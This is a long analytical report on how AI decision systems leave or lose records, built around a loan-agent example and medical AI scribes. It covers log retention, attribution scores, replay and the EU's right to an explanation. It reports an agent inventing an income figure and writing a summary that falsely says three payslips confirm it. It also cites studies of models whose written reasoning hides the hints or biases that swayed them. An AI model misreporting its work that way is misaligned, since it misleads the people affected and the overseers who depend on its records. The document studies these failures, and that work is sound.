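|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, such as inputs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Decision logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opaque |
| Thresholds and boundaries | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Indicators of quality | Yes | Partly | Partly | Opaque |
| Overrides and escalations | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
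| Time and sequence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

"Yes" means that the system produces the information by design, and "partly" means that someone has to add logging or another tool. "No" means that added logging could not supply the information, and "opaque" means that the information exists inside the system but cannot be extracted. Even a rule engine gets only "partly" for time and sequence, because the rules alone do not produce the linked entries that would reveal later tampering.

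A more automated system can rank higher than a less automated one. A learned model combined with rules may run without any human review, yet it scores higher than a learned model whose decisions a person reviews. The rules provide explicit thresholds and a stated cause for each escalation, whereas a reviewer may step in without recording why.

These scores are one author's judgements about designs, not measurements of working systems, and they depend heavily on how much "partly" counts. If "partly" earns half a point, the order stays the same, but the learned model with human review rises from 0.17 to 0.58. Much of its low score therefore comes from gaps in logging that a bank could fill.

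The zero for agents applies only to groups of agents that divide a task and delegate parts of it to one another. Solozobov excludes simpler single agents with predictable tools, and the loan agent, which calls two tools, is probably closer to these. Some of the ratings look too strict. A bank could require an officer to approve every loan and record each approval, even if several agents had prepared the file. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also store its token probabilities, which give at least some indication of quality.

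### Files that only an alarm creates

The claim that silent failure reduces the records left behind amounts to this:

P(usable record | silent failure) < P(usable record | signalled failure)

Most obviously, a silent failure does not create the paperwork that a warning would. When the rule engine halts, the record gains an error code, a message from the clerk and a second photograph. When the agent writes €2,600, the application proceeds like any other, without these additions.

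Solozobov describes the same pattern in fraud detection. Suppose a fraudulent transaction would score 0.85 with up-to-date data but scores 0.62 because the data are stale, which puts it below the threshold for review. A wrongly flagged good transaction would probably lead to a review, an appeal and a case file. The missed fraud leaves only a decision record that looks the same as the record of a harmless payment, so nobody can tell which decisions were wrong even from a complete archive.

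Wrongly flagged cases leave such files only if someone contests them. Solozobov writes that people whose welfare payments stop automatically, or gig workers whose accounts a platform closes, may have no practical way to appeal. A harmful decision can then be as hard to find in the archive as a missed fraud, even though the person affected noticed it immediately.

The effect is stronger if an organisation stores full records only after a warning. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000 applications. Its system flags 50, of which 20 are wrong, and makes 40 silent errors among the other 950. The bank then has full records for 20 of its 60 errors. If it also keeps full records for a random tenth of the unflagged cases, it can expect to have them for 24. In general, if a share s of errors triggers a warning and the bank samples a share r of the unflagged cases, the share of errors with a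 full record is

s + (1 − s) × r

When r is 1, silence makes no difference. Zhou and colleagues take this approach in a safety system for small language models. The system records every decision to allow or block a request or an answer, along with the policy and evidence behind it. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a similar rule that agents may make no lasting change without a record. Under this rule, the agent could not write €2,600 into the loan file without also storing an entry about the change, even if nothing seemed wrong.

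### Probabilities lost at output

The software discards the agent's 40% probability for "2,600" when it turns the model's distribution into text. This design choice makes the failure silent and the record less informative. If the software had passed on the 40%, the officer would have had a warning and the file would have had a useful entry. The silence does not cause the loss of the probability, because the software discards it for right and wrong answers alike.

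Storing some of the probabilities takes little space. For a 500-token summary, keeping the 20 most likely tokens at each step produces 10,000 pairs of token and probability, or about 80 kilobytes at eight bytes a pair. Storing the probability of every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary at each step would take about 100 megabytes, so a bank would probably keep only the most likely ones.

An investigator may also be able to recover the probabilities later. Although sampling is random, a model with the same parameters and the same preceding text will compute the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. If the bank has kept the exact prompt, the photographs, the output and the model, it can work out how likely "2,600" was. If it rents the model, it depends on the provider to keep that version available and to disclose probabilities.

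Chang and Chang observe that a model's written reasoning is also discarded once the model has answered. Other designs keep more. Temel's *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a recorder for warehouse robots that stores the actions the robot rejected and the conditions under which it would have chosen them. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the recorder logged that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

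### Records that expire too early

Most organisations do not keep every record indefinitely. If an organisation stores a record for D days and someone discovers the failure after T days, the record is useful only if T is less than D. For a signalled failure, T is close to zero, so almost any storage period is long enough, but for a silent failure T could be months. If the bank deletes photographs after 90 days and the applicant first misses a payment after five months, the blurred photograph of the payslip will be gone.

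Temel's design shows how storage costs can make this worse. Each robot makes ten decisions a second and produces 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of records a day. Storing six months of records for 100,000 robots would take more than 30 petabytes. Temel therefore proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours. After that, the system would keep complete records only for flagged decisions, and summaries for routine ones.

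A silent failure is by definition unlikely to have a flag. Temel responds that the detailed records from around the time of an incident will still be available, together with the summaries. That would work for a collision, which people notice at once, but not for a misread label that sends the wrong goods to a customer, who complains a week later. In the personal assistant discussed earlier, some failures went unnoticed for weeks, so keeping detailed records for 24 hours would have been of little use.

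### Records that an outside provider holds

When an organisation buys an AI service, part of the record may exist only on the provider's computers, if it exists at all. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial products that write medical notes. None gave them a version identifier, so they could label the notes only by date, some from June 2026 and the rest from August. A clinic with only this information could not fill in the version field of a decision record or find out whether an update had caused a run of errors.

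Records can also be hard to combine. Solozobov cites Bisht (2026), who found that organisations trying to assemble a decision's complete history often have to match entries from systems with different formats, time intervals and storage periods. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property.

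A provider that doesn't retain records loses those of signalled failures as well as silent ones. But a warning gives the customer a reason to save a copy, or to ask for one before the provider deletes the data.

### Medical notes and erased audio

The clearest case of silent failure leading to the loss of evidence comes from medicine. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. More than 40% of Australian doctors use one, according to a Digital Rights Watch report described in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such products are in use in England, and that the patients' organisation Healthwatch England found scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong.

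In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that the company Nabla erased the original audio behind its tool's transcripts for "data safety reasons", which left nothing to check the transcripts against. Nabla estimated that clinicians had used the tool for about seven million visits. It had built the tool on Whisper, an OpenAI transcription model that sometimes invented whole sentences. In one recording that researchers examined, Whisper had made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

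NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary as accurate, unless it needs them for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A clinician who notices an invented symptom can correct it while the recording still exists, but one who misses it signs the note, which permits the deletion. The evidence of an error is therefore most likely to be deleted when the error has entered the patient's record.

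The guidance also tells organisations to pause deletion when a patient requests a copy of their data. This helps a patient who already suspects a mistake, but one who does not know that the note is wrong has little reason to make a request before the data is deleted.

Fox and colleagues give some idea of how many errors a clinician would have to catch. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three products, which produced 565 notes. They used an AI model to search the notes for possible errors, then a panel of models to try to refute the more important ones by comparing each note with the full transcript. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of notes. The figure was 24.8% after excluding invented names, sexes and dates, some of which a linked patient record might have prevented.

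Many of these errors resemble the invented payslip figure. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Another note described a physical examination, although the consultation took place by telephone and the clinician had said that they could not examine the patient. An invented examination looks the same as a real one in a note, but Fox and colleagues could identify these errors because they still had the transcripts.

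The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. Two clinicians together upheld 32 of the 33 panel findings they checked, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. This suggests that the panel was too strict, or that clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer shows them.

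Other studies use different measures. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) in which doctors found accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes about their own patients. They also cite a company study by Palm and colleagues (2025), which found unsupported content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. Fox and colleagues did not test human-written notes, so their own figure does not show that scribes are less accurate than doctors. They also did not measure how many errors a clinician would catch before signing.

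A clinic could have a language model check each note before it deletes the audio. In related tests that Fox and colleagues describe, models were fairly good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with missing content. Such a check might catch the invented examination, but it would often miss an allergy the scribe had left out.

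### Silence without missing records, and the reverse

One could object that none of this follows from probability. A computer can store a language model's inputs and outputs as easily as those of a rule engine. Software can even repeat a random draw if it saves the random seed and runs under the same conditions.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* proposes a log that would include the score from each automatic check. Employees of a company that sells such systems wrote the paper, and its case study uses illustrative figures, so it shows what a log could contain but not how well one works in practice. Temel's simulation provides a rough test. Its recorder captured the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice in 98.1% of 500 decisions, although Temel also states that 23 of the records were incomplete, which would make it 95.4%. The gaps came from faults that Temel had built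 into the simulation, not from the use of probabilities. These faults cut some explanations short and made the program run out of time on others.

The objection is right that silence and missing records are separate problems. Each can occur with or without the other:

| | A usable record exists | No usable record exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent failure** | The agent invents €2,600, but the bank keeps the photograph and a log of the model's calls | A scribe invents an examination, the clinician signs the note and the clinic deletes the audio |
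| **Signalled failure** | The rule engine halts, and the bank saves the error code and the clerk's request | The rule engine halts, and the clerk closes the message without saving it |

However, the two may still tend to occur together. Early expiry and alarm-triggered storage affect silent failures more than signalled ones, because in both cases keeping the record depends on someone noticing a problem. Discarded probabilities and providers that keep no records affect all decisions. An organisation could prevent most of these losses by changing what it stores and for how long, so the claim describes common practice better than it describes probabilistic systems themselves.

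A comparison of three designs for answering questions about a database shows how silent failure and poor records can share a cause. In *Never the Number*, published in August 2026, Wu describes work at Apple between 2021 and 2024 on a system for sales staff who could not read database queries. The staff asked questions such as how many phones a city's stores had sold, and acted on the answers.

For most of that time, Apple used a design based on a few thousand question templates. A language model helped users complete their questions, but fixed code matched the result to a template. The user confirmed the wording, and more fixed code produced the database query. If no template fitted, the system declined and suggested questions it could answer. In the second design, a language model wrote the query itself. This design handled a wider range of questions, but its wrong answers were fluent and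 contained plausible numbers, and Apple never deployed it. In the third, an agent used tools to look up names and dates before writing a query. It could also give fluent wrong answers, but its tool calls left a partial trail. This design eventually replaced the first.

Some stores belonged to both the premium and standard categories, so adding the two categories' sales counted those stores twice. The template system detected that it could not express a request for both categories and prompted the user to choose one. A model that wrote its own query could return the inflated total with no sign of a problem.

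Wu rates the template design as fully auditable even without logs, because the same confirmed question always leads to the same query, and rates the auditability of the second design, in which the model wrote its own queries, as "none". In this comparison, the design that failed visibly was also the easiest to reconstruct, and both advantages came from the fixed mapping between question and query. But Apple could have saved every query the model wrote, so the second design's rating does not reflect a technical limit. Even with the template design, an investigator reconstructing an old answer would need records of the confirmed question, the templates in use that day and the sales data as they stood then.

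The template system also came close to a signalled failure with no record. Users could see when it declined to answer, but the team did not count those cases separately, which Wu regrets, so it did not know how often they occurred. Wu gives no accuracy figures for any of the designs, so readers can compare how they failed but not how often.

### False entries and the cost to privacy

A complete record can still be wrong. Solozobov notes that a decision record contains the values the system received, which may differ from those it should have received. The agent's summary, which states that three payslips confirm the income, would go into the file like any other entry. In the personal assistant discussed earlier, a script put together a review and recorded that a language model had written it. The entry for human action can also mislead, because an officer who studied the documents and one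 who clicked "approve" without opening them may leave the same record.

Automatic checks can also add false entries to the record. The system in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* searches the source documents for each value the model extracts. If it searched all three payslips for "2,600", it would find the figure on both readable ones and might log the invented income as confirmed. To prevent this, the check would need to look for the figure beside the right month.

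Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can obscure a decision, intentionally or not, by supplying too much information or the wrong kind. A log of every model call might run to hundreds of pages, but an applicant who wants to know which income the bank used would need only one line.

Detailed records also expose the people in them. A full log of the loan agent could contain several copies of the applicant's payslips, one for each model call that included them. A recorded consultation may contain information about relatives who never agreed to a recording. NHS England tells organisations to delete data from temporary locations once the final record is in place, so that they do not hold duplicates or keep information for longer than necessary. Even checking for errors reduces privacy, because the method Fox and colleagues used sends each transcript to two AI providers.

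Removing personal details helps, but it can also remove evidence. Some of the scribes invented names for patients whose real names were inaudible. To detect this in anonymised data, a clinic has to use the same replacement for a name in both the transcript and the note, because blanking names out also removes the invented ones.

Organisations can reduce what they keep without discarding everything. A clinic, for example, could store the audio of a random sample of consultations for a few months. When Fox and colleagues looked at 115 of their notes, the error rate came within four percentage points of the full result, with a margin of error from 20.5% to 36.6%. With a sample of that size, the clinic can estimate roughly how well its scribe is performing, but the sample doesn't help a patient whose recording was not in it.

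A bank could also delete the payslip photograph and keep a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. Solozobov's record format stores such a hash of a model's inputs. If the applicant still had the photograph she sent, the bank could use the hash to confirm that it was the same file. If she had deleted it too, the hash would not reveal what the payslip looked like.

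## Whether the rule or reason behind an output can be recorded

The applied rule is the rule that determined the outcome of a decision. It can differ from the rule in force, which a bank can simply store, and from the rule someone cites afterwards.

Asking what would have happened under a different rule can show whether a rule decided an output or was only cited for it. Suppose the loan agent put the average income at €2,600 and recommended approval under a policy that required €2,500. If it would have recommended approval even with a requirement of €2,700, the income rule did not decide the case, although the agent might still cite it.

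### Rules that fire and rules in a prompt

Each rule in a rule engine has a condition and "fires" when that condition holds. The program can store the name of every rule that fires and the values that triggered it. For the invented application, this trace would have one line, showing that the rule for missing income fired because the program found two figures instead of three.

Expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of the 1970s and 1980s, could print on request the rules they had used to reach a conclusion. One example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to advise doctors on infections. Its traces were accurate but did not always include the reason for a rule. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but the rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth.

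A trace also has to identify which version of the rule was applied. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test case about an account suspected of referral abuse. The category "No Violation" had four points, and "Misleading Ad Copy", which calls for closing the account, had three. The original rule selects the category with the highest score, so the account stays open. Under an amended rule, the closure category takes priority, so the account is closed on the same facts.

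No written rule connects the applicant's income with the scoring model's 6%. The only written rule in that decision is the 8% cut-off. The model's whole formula produced the result and could be called the applied rule, but it may contain thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually, so quoting it would not tell the applicant why she got 6%.

A language model can have a policy in its prompt and still not follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) measured how often coding agents followed a file of policies. Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2%. Many lending rules are conditional, such as "if the average income is below €2,500, refuse the loan".

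A model can depart from a rule it has just restated correctly. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played simulated poker. Before each move, it wrote down its chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if its chance of winning was below the break-even chance, raise if it was more than five points above, and otherwise call. In one hand, the model put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%, restated the rule, and then called instead of raising because the hand had only "marginal strength".

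In a later run, 13.9% of the model's decisions contradicted its own rule in this way. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced this to 6.8%. Almost all the departures in the first run were towards caution, so an unwritten preference seems to have overridden the written rule. A record of these hands would contain the right rule next to a decision that the rule did not produce. However, the model put each item on a labelled line, so a program could detect the contradiction. A bank could ask its agent for the same format.

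Asking a model to cite the rules it used gives weaker evidence. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models that judged posts under a written policy and found that 36.7% of the rules were never cited by either of two models. The citations alone don't show whether those rules were irrelevant to the posts or influenced decisions without being cited.

If a program can check a rule, a bank can have the language model read the payslips and ordinary code compare the average income with €2,500. The applied rule is then as easy to record as in a rule engine. But if the model made up the income, the trace would still show a correct rule applied to it.

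Vaguer rules still need a language model or a person to interpret them. The prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* first extracts individual rules from a bank's lending policy, then checks each application against them. The extracted rules were highly stable across repeated runs, so the bank can at least store a fixed list of what the model was supposed to check.

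### Attribution scores

Attribution scores divide a model's output among its inputs. One common method, Shapley values, starts from a comparison case such as an average applicant and switches the inputs one at a time to those of the real applicant. It measures how much the output changes at each step, then averages each input's changes over every possible order.

Suppose an average applicant has a 5% probability of default. A second applicant has a lower income and more debt. Either her income or her debt alone would raise the probability to 7%, but together they raise it to 15%. Replacing the average applicant's income with hers first, and then the debt, adds two percentage points for income and eight for debt. Replacing the debt first adds two points for debt and eight for income. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of five points, and the scores add up to the ten-point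 difference between the applicants.

These scores show which inputs the model used and whether each one raised or lowered the result, but they do not predict what would happen if the applicant changed something. If she paid off the extra debt, her probability would fall by eight points, not five, to 7%, which is below the bank's 8% cut-off.

The scores also depend on the comparison case. If the applicant is compared with an average applicant, the €2,800 that replaced her missing income gets a score of exactly zero, because the average applicant has the same income. A loan officer might conclude that her latest income played no part in the decision, even if the model would have rejected her with the true figure of €1,700.

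Some attribution methods do not describe the model at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a test by Adebayo and colleagues that replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers. If a method still produces the same explanation, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. The paper applies a similar standard to newer tools that translate a language model's internal activity into sentences. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" should be trusted only if it correctly predicts how the model behaves when conditions change, however convincing it sounds.

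### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank could store this text with the loan file. Its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but leave out what influenced the output.

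Researchers cannot directly read the true reason for a model's output, so they add something to the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model first judges that a colleague who stays late is being generous. When the prompt also hints at secrecy, the model instead judges that the colleague is taking credit. If the new explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, it has left out what changed the answer.

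Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or information hidden in the question's metadata, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For users' suggestions, which could easily occur in a bank, it was only 53.9%.

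The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For users' suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

It also matters which text an organisation keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer:

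| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A bank that stored only final answers would lose most of these references. But a keyword search probably overcounts disclosures of influence, because a model's output can mention a hint without indicating that the model relied on it.

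Models are more likely to mention a hint when they have to work through it to use it. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged correct hints in the form of equations more than 80% of the time on two sets of mathematics problems, but the rate for simple correct hints was often below 10%. Training also affects how often models mention what influenced them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models did so significantly more often than other models.

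Decisions about people may be a harder case, because a model can easily give an acceptable reason for either outcome. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés under instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple prompts, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. The rule against discrimination did not fully determine the outcomes, even though it was in every prompt.

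Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. For the loan test, they gave seven models 2,500 synthetic applications. A language model proposed factors that might matter, and the researchers generated two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They counted an influence as hidden if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

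Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more applications when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that suggested good English by 4.8 points and those with a formal tone by 4.4 points.

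Many other factors that shifted decisions did appear in the reasoning, and the models in both studies are no longer current. But an auditor could not tell from the text of a single unfaithful explanation that religion had affected the decision.

Other stated reasons are easier to check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and name what a rejected one lacked. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact it supposedly lacked. When a complaint was true, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved choices towards the rejected profile significantly more than an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason apparently had some influence. A second group showed no significant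 effect.

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. They helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Written reasoning therefore contains information about how a model decides, which makes it useful for finding things to test. But explanations that help on average can still be wrong about a particular decision.

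### Changing one input

A counterfactual test changes one input, runs the system again and compares the results. The bank could test the scoring model by replacing the filled-in income of €2,800 with €1,700. If the probability of default rises from 6% to 11%, which is above the cut-off, the filled-in income decided the case. This conclusion doesn't rely on any explanation from the model, and one rerun is enough if the scoring model has no randomness.

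When a language model samples its output, testing the effect of an input takes many reruns. Suppose the model approves an application in 70 of 100 runs with the original input and in 40 of 100 with a changed one. The input clearly affects the approval rate, but it remains uncertain whether any single approval depended on it. At most 40 of the original 70 approvals would also have happened with the changed input, so at least 30 depended on the original input. At most 60 did, because the changed input led to only 60 refusals. The chance that a given approval depended on the original input is therefore between 30/70 and 60/70, or 43% and 86%.

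Large tests of a whole system also do not show which individual decisions a factor changed. The 3.7-point difference that Arcuschin and colleagues found amounts to about 92 more approvals across 2,500 applications, but it does not show which applicants were approved because of religion.

Changing one input at a time can also miss a real cause. If an applicant has a low income and a recent default, and either would be enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, so neither appears to matter. An investigator has to change both together to find the reason.

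It is also hard to change only one thing. In Rastogi's experiment, the same irrelevant sentence affected the model's choices more when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. Some of the apparent effect of a missing fact can therefore come from adding text in a particular place. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check their paired applications for unintended differences, which removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

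The method also finds only influences that someone thinks to test. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their procedure detected 85% of the planted biases, but they had chosen those biases themselves. A bank that never tested writing style would not discover that formal applications did better.

The bank has to run the test itself rather than ask the model what change would have reversed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models' answers to this question are unreliable. Models tended to propose changes so large that they would obviously reverse the decision, and when asked for the smallest sufficient change, they often proposed one that did not reverse it.

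### Running the same decision again

Replay repeats the original decision with nothing changed. If the result matches, the bank has evidence that its record of the inputs and settings is complete. A match doesn't explain the result, but replay provides the unchanged run that every counterfactual test needs for comparison.

Sampling normally produces different outputs from the same input. The output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and should therefore give the same output each time.

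The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to affect the larger number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for every token. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of these additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at a busy time than at a quiet one.

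These differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight that he was born in "New York City".

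The company fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to process 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation. Identical answers are guaranteed only with the same hardware and software versions, so a decision record would need to include both.

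An organisation that rents a model usually can't make this change itself, but it can run the request many times and see how often the original answer comes up. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different explanations in different runs, so a replay that reproduces the decision might come with a different reason for it.

Investigators cannot replay a decision once the provider withdraws the model, and a newer version is a poor substitute. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no significant difference. An investigator who used the 2026 model to examine a 2023 rejection would find no sign of the earlier bias.

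### What the EU's right to an explanation requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator. An automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

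Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. But the information it provided, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough, and another court then asked the CJEU what CK could demand.

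The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company also had to explain how it reached the real result.

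If an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. In March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority sent a notice about the ruling to the trade association for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

"Procedure and principles" is broader than "rule", so a system without an applied rule can still meet the requirement. The CJEU said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which a counterfactual test can show. A bank using a scoring model could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been €3,000 lower. If it used a language-model agent, it might have to say that a change in her data raised the approval rate from 40% to 70%, which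 is clear enough but gives her less to contest.

Attribution scores could also help, because they identify the data that counted for and against the applicant. To meet the CJEU's standard, the bank would have to calculate the scores from the model that made the decision and explain them in plain language. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted the data equally was short and easy to read, but it did not explain why CK was refused. In the loan example, the bank would also have to disclose that the €2,800 was an average, not the applicant's own income.

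A model's written reasoning is the easiest of these to read, but on its own it is poor evidence of what the system "actually applied". If the bank passed the agent's summary on to the applicant, she would read that three payslips confirmed her income. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) raises a similar issue about mortgage refusals in the United States, where the rules on stating reasons assume that the lender writes those reasons. It also raises the question of whether a model's stated reason should have to be traceable to facts in the application.

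Replay would not satisfy the requirement by itself, because a technical reproduction of the decision does not explain it to the applicant. Replay would mainly help an authority or court check the bank's explanation. An expert in the Austrian case proposed another check, in which Dun & Bradstreet would disclose the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. The CJEU did not make this disclosure a general requirement.

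The ruling applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it may not cover a loan decision that an officer really makes. The bank also cannot explain a silent failure, such as its agent making up an income figure, until it discovers the failure itself.

### Whether people do any better

A bank could reply that its loan officers do not meet this standard either. An officer may refuse an applicant on a general impression and look for a supporting rule afterwards. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen that face.

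This is a good argument against banning AI decisions merely because a model's explanations can be unfaithful, but a weaker one for trusting those explanations. A bank can run a model thousands of times with one fact changed, which it could never do with an officer, so it has less reason to rely on the model's own account. A hidden preference in a widely used model can also affect far more applicants than one officer's prejudice.

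An officer who is questioned later may remember that the payslip was blurred. But if the bank asks the agent months later why it wrote €2,600, the model will usually have no memory of the decision and will produce a new explanation from whatever is in the file.

For some purposes, though, a reason written afterwards is enough. To decide whether the loan was justified, a reviewer can compare the stated reason, whoever wrote it, with the policy and the payslips. The agent's claim about the three payslips would fail that check.

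## How missing records affect accountability for harm

Suppose the applicant in the loan example cannot keep up her repayments and wants someone held accountable for the decision to lend to her. The bank still has the approval on file but has deleted the photograph of her third payslip. Whether the deletion protects the bank depends on what accountability involves.

### What it means to be accountable

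In a widely used 2007 account of accountability, the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes the actor, who must answer for a decision, from the forum, which can judge the decision and impose consequences. In the loan example, the actor could be the bank, the loan officer or the company that supplied the agent. The forum could be a court, a regulator or the bank's own board.

Causing a harm is different from being accountable for it. The employer who cut the applicant's hours, the blurred photograph and the agent's invented figure all contributed to the bad loan, but a photograph can't answer questions about it. Moral blame depends on what a person knew or should have known. An officer who had no way to tell that the agent was guessing may deserve no blame and still have to explain the approval. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can fall on someone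 who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

A good record can also protect people who decided reasonably but were unlucky. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that reviewers of a harmful decision should ask whether the people who made it disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. If the bank had tested its agent on hundreds of blurred payslips and found no invented figures, losing those test results could hurt the bank more than the applicant.

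### The responsibility gap

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for its faults, a problem she called "many hands". People regard bugs as inevitable. They blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

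Better records would help most with the problem of many hands. If a log showed who chose to fill missing incomes with averages and who approved that choice, a regulator would know whom to question. The log would not stop a licence from excluding liability.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines also create what he called a responsibility gap. We hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. If responsibility requires control, and neither had control, nobody is responsible for the harm.

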